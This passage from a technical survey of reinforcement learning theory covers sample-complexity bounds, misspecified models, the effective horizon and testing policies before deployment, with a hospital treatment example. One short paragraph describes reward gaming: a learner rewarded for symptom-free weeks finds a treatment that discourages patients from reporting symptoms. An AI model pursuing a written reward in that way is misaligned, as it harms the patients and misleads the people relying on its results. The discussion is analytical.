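If each patient's state includes a scan or a page of notes, the learner may never see the same state twice, and S is effectively infinite. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies what a learner can achieve here without assumptions about the task. The learner receives a set of candidate policies, such as all those a certain neural network can represent, and has to find one nearly as good as the best in the set.

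The equivalent goal is achievable in supervised learning, where the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such general result. For some sets of candidates, a learner needs at least about

min(Aᴴ, number of policies, S × A) / ε²

samples, with total reward between 0 and 1. This holds even if a simulator lets the learner start from any state. Three simple methods come close to the three terms:

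- The learner can run every candidate policy often enough to measure its value.
- It can use a tabular algorithm, if S is small.
- It can choose every action at random and use each episode to evaluate all the policies that would have made the same choices. A given policy matches a random episode once in Aᴴ episodes.

With a neural network and a stream of new states, only the Aᴴ term is left, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. For a choice among 5 treatments each week for 20 weeks, this term is about 95 trillion, before dividing by ε².

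Theorems for large problems avoid this number by assuming structure, such as values that are linear in known features. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, point out that no known features satisfy such strong assumptions in the tasks people care about. The eluder dimension, which allows some nonlinear models, can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network. The more general decision-estimation coefficient may be finite for these tasks, but it is intractable to compute.

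Expert help can also reduce the number of samples needed. Li considers a learner that can ask an expert how good any action is in any state. If the expert's own policy is among the candidates, the number of samples grows only polynomially in A, H and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Otherwise, it can again grow with the number of different situations the candidate policies can lead to. This second case may well apply when the expert is a doctor who notices things that the network's inputs leave out.

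### A model that is slightly wrong

A user might hope that an assumption which nearly holds gives a guarantee that nearly holds. The analysis of Frozen Policy Iteration gives a price for the error. Ke and colleagues write κ for the largest error that remains when the best linear formula in d features predicts the value of an action. Their regret bound is of order

√(d²H⁶T) + √d H²κT

Dividing the bound by T makes the first term shrink to zero as T grows but leaves the second at √d H²κ per episode. For d = 10, H = 20 and κ = 0.01, the second term is 12.6 out of a maximum reward of 20, although the formula is never off by more than 0.01. After about 40 million episodes, the second term is larger than the first, and more data barely improve the guarantee. The PAC version has a lower floor, limiting the number of ε-mistakes only for ε above a constant times √d Hκ. In this example, √d Hκ is 0.63.

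The factors √d and H may come partly from the proof technique, but a learner that relies only on the features cannot avoid some error. If two treatments have identical features and cure rates of 0.60 and 0.58, the learner gives them the same estimate however many patients it treats. The learner then cannot be guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, and no guarantee can hold for every ε at once.

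Adding features can lower κ, but it raises d. The guarantee still holds under the assumption that Ke and colleagues use, because an extra feature never makes the best linear formula worse. Under Bellman completeness, another common assumption, adding a feature can invalidate the guarantee.

Steier recommends testing the linear model before relying on a linear bound. The user collects data with random actions, fits the value estimates, and checks on fresh data how far each estimate is from the reward plus the estimate for the next state. If these errors grow with the horizon, the linear model is wrong. He warns in particular against applying such bounds to features taken from an arbitrary neural network.

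### Rewards as written and a world that stays the same

All the guarantees measure how far the learner falls short of optimal on the reward that the user wrote down. If a hospital rewards weeks in which patients report no symptoms, a treatment that discourages reporting will score well. A learner with a strong guarantee will reliably find that treatment, and a tighter bound only means that it does so sooner.

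The theorems also assume that the probabilities never change. Suppose that bacteria become resistant after a million patients, and the cure rate of the best of the three treatments drops from 0.60 to 0.30. R-MAX with ε = 0.05 uses only its first 3,830 results for each treatment, so it keeps choosing the same one and loses an average of 0.28 cures per later patient. An elimination algorithm that has discarded the second-best treatment cannot return to it. UCB1 keeps updating its averages and can recover, but slowly. If it has given the formerly best treatment to about a million patients, that treatment's average needs roughly 70,000 further results to fall to 0.58, the cure rate of the second-best.

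### Do the bounds predict practice?

Defenders of the theory do not expect a hospital to use a minimax bound to decide how many patients it needs, because a task can be much easier than the hardest one of the same size. In the three-treatment example, UCB loses far fewer cures than its worst-case bound allows. The theory has also improved algorithms. Researchers developed variance-based bonuses while searching for the optimal rate, and UBEV's smaller bonus sped up learning in simulation. When Ke and colleagues ran their algorithm on two standard balancing tasks, it learned better with the "freezing" step that their proof requires than without it.

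Critics reply that the most successful systems use different methods. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy or the value estimates in a neural network and usually explores by acting partly at random. Random exploration often works, although in the worst case it needs a number of episodes exponential in H.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how well existing bounds predict when deep reinforcement learning works. They took 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks, including 67 based on Atari games, with up to tens of millions of states per task. They listed every state and transition so they could compute the bounds exactly, then ran two popular deep learning algorithms for 5 million steps on each task. PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, found an optimal policy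 in 95 tasks, and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, did so in 117.

| Bound based on | Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | Typical error factor | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying all action sequences | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Reaching every state by random actions | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
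| Planning a limited number of steps ahead | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would be right in 61% of the tasks, so the bounds in the first and third rows add little. The optimistic bound, which counts states and actions, is close in absolute terms but barely helps rank the tasks by difficulty. The theorem covers algorithms that explore with bonuses, and PPO does not, so this result does not show a flaw in the theorem.

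### The effective horizon

The last row of the table comes from an unexpected pattern in the data. In 104 of the 155 tasks, it is optimal to always take the action that leads to the highest average reward when all later actions are random. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104 tasks (77%) but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the pattern into an algorithm called GORP ("greedy over random policy"). At each step of the task, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and moves on to the next step. This takes H²Aᵏm steps of experience in total. The effective horizon is the number h for which Aʰ = Aᵏm, with the best choice of k and m, so the total is H²Aʰ instead of roughly HAᴴ.

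If every correct action earns an immediate reward of 1, a few random episodes are enough to identify the correct first action, and h is small however long the task. It stays small even if all these rewards arrive at the end, because the random episodes run to the end. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and h is about as large as H.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps of experience. The bound based on the effective horizon, which is at most 10.2 here, is about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even the tighter bound is too high by a factor of about 100.

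The measure also changes when a task gives extra rewards for partial progress, whereas three of the four rival bounds do not depend on the rewards at all. When Laidlaw and colleagues added such rewards to simple grid tasks, the predicted and actual changes in learning time were modestly correlated, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

The effective horizon explains results after the fact but does not certify a system in advance. Computing it exactly requires a full table of the task, which nobody has for a hospital. Its definition requires only an even chance of finding the optimal policy, whereas a hospital would want a failure probability δ far below 0.5. The 2023 analysis also leaves out random transitions and a neural network's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

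Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, addressed both omissions. They made the same tasks random by repeating the previous action with 25% probability at each step. In more than half of them, a policy still earned at least 95% of the optimal reward by always choosing the action with the highest expected reward if all later actions were random. Their algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, fits a model such as a neural network to the results, and uses it to look a few steps ahead. They prove an output-form PAC bound that is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon. The bound requires the fitted model to predict well on new data of the same kind as its training data, which neural networks usually do. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the tasks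 where both failed.

This guarantee applies to learning with neural networks, but it covers only the final policy and permits thousands of random episodes during training, so it suits a simulator better than a hospital ward. Conserva and colleagues trained agents on identical tasks with different observations, such as a short list of numbers or an image of the screen, and found that performance often depended more on the observations than on the difficulty of the task. A difficulty measure computed from the table of states misses this effect because it gives both versions of a task the same score.

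*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the pattern behind the effective horizon. It studies policies that use a sequence model to pick actions that tend to come before a high reward. Such a policy chooses its current action as if the unmodified model would choose all the later ones, much as GORP assumes random play. The mismatch between these assumed later actions and the policy's own was often severe in small deterministic tasks with a large effective horizon. The paper suggests that deep learning algorithms approximate policies of this kind.

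### Training language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training large language models, a setting far outside the range of tabular bounds. If each word fragment counts as an action, a model with 50,000 fragments that writes an answer 1,000 fragments long has Aᴴ = 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, a number with about 4,700 digits. Training works because it starts from a model that can already solve some problems instead of from random text. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, the learner gets a success to reinforce about that often.

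*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies "thinking" actions, which earn no reward and leave the problem unchanged, like the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It proves that an optimal policy never thinks, because thinking only delays the reward. An improvement step can still select a thinking action, but only if the current policy does better after the thought than before it. Thinking therefore appears when a thought can lead the starting policy to better behaviour it is already capable of.

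In their example, an agent on a line of ten positions starts with one mode that walks away from the goal and another that walks towards it. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch modes before walking. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without switching. They also prove that thinking can shorten the effective horizon in tasks with a goal to reach, and they found the conditions that the theory requires in tests on open-source language models. However, their analysis of when thinking emerges assumes that each round of improvement uses the exact value of every action, so it gives no number of training examples, failure probability or limit on bad answers.

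### Checking a policy before deployment

A hospital that cannot rely on a theorem about learning can still test the finished policy. The test works equally well whether the policy is a table or a neural network with billions of parameters.

The easiest test uses existing records. It is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, each patient's treatment involved five yes-or-no decisions, and doctors chose each option about half the time. A new policy would agree with the doctors on all five decisions for about one patient in 32, or 312 patients. If 60% of those patients recovered, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the policy's true recovery rate is at least 53%, which is better than a standard of care with a 50% recovery rate. If doctors favoured some options, the hospital has to give more weight to patients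 whose treatment was unusual.

The number of matching records falls quickly with more decisions. With 20 decisions instead of five, about one patient in a million would match, and 10,000 records would probably contain none. Steier calls this the coverage problem and treats it as the main obstacle to learning from records. If the records never include some situations that the new policy leads to, no amount of similar data can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions. He recommends estimating coverage first and setting a threshold for deployment. Below it, the hospital should report a range for the policy's value and wait for more data.

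Even with good coverage, factors missing from the data can bias an estimate. If doctors gave one drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and the records do not mention frailty, the drug will look worse than it is. The confidence interval does not allow for this, since it measures only the effect of chance.

A trial on new patients avoids the problem, and the hospital can limit the harm by running it in stages, as drug developers do. If it plans stages of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 patients and divides a total failure probability of 0.05 equally among them, the margin of error on the cure rate is about 14 percentage points after the first stage, 4.5 after the second and 1.4 after the third. The first stage can detect only a very bad policy, but it limits exposure to 100 patients.

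A test of this kind applies only to the version of the policy that the hospital tested, so a system that keeps learning needs a new test after each update. With 52 updates a year and a total failure probability of 0.05 across their tests, each test needs about 2.3 times as many patients as a single test with the same margin. The hospital also has to repeat the test when its patients or their illnesses change, even if the policy stays the same.
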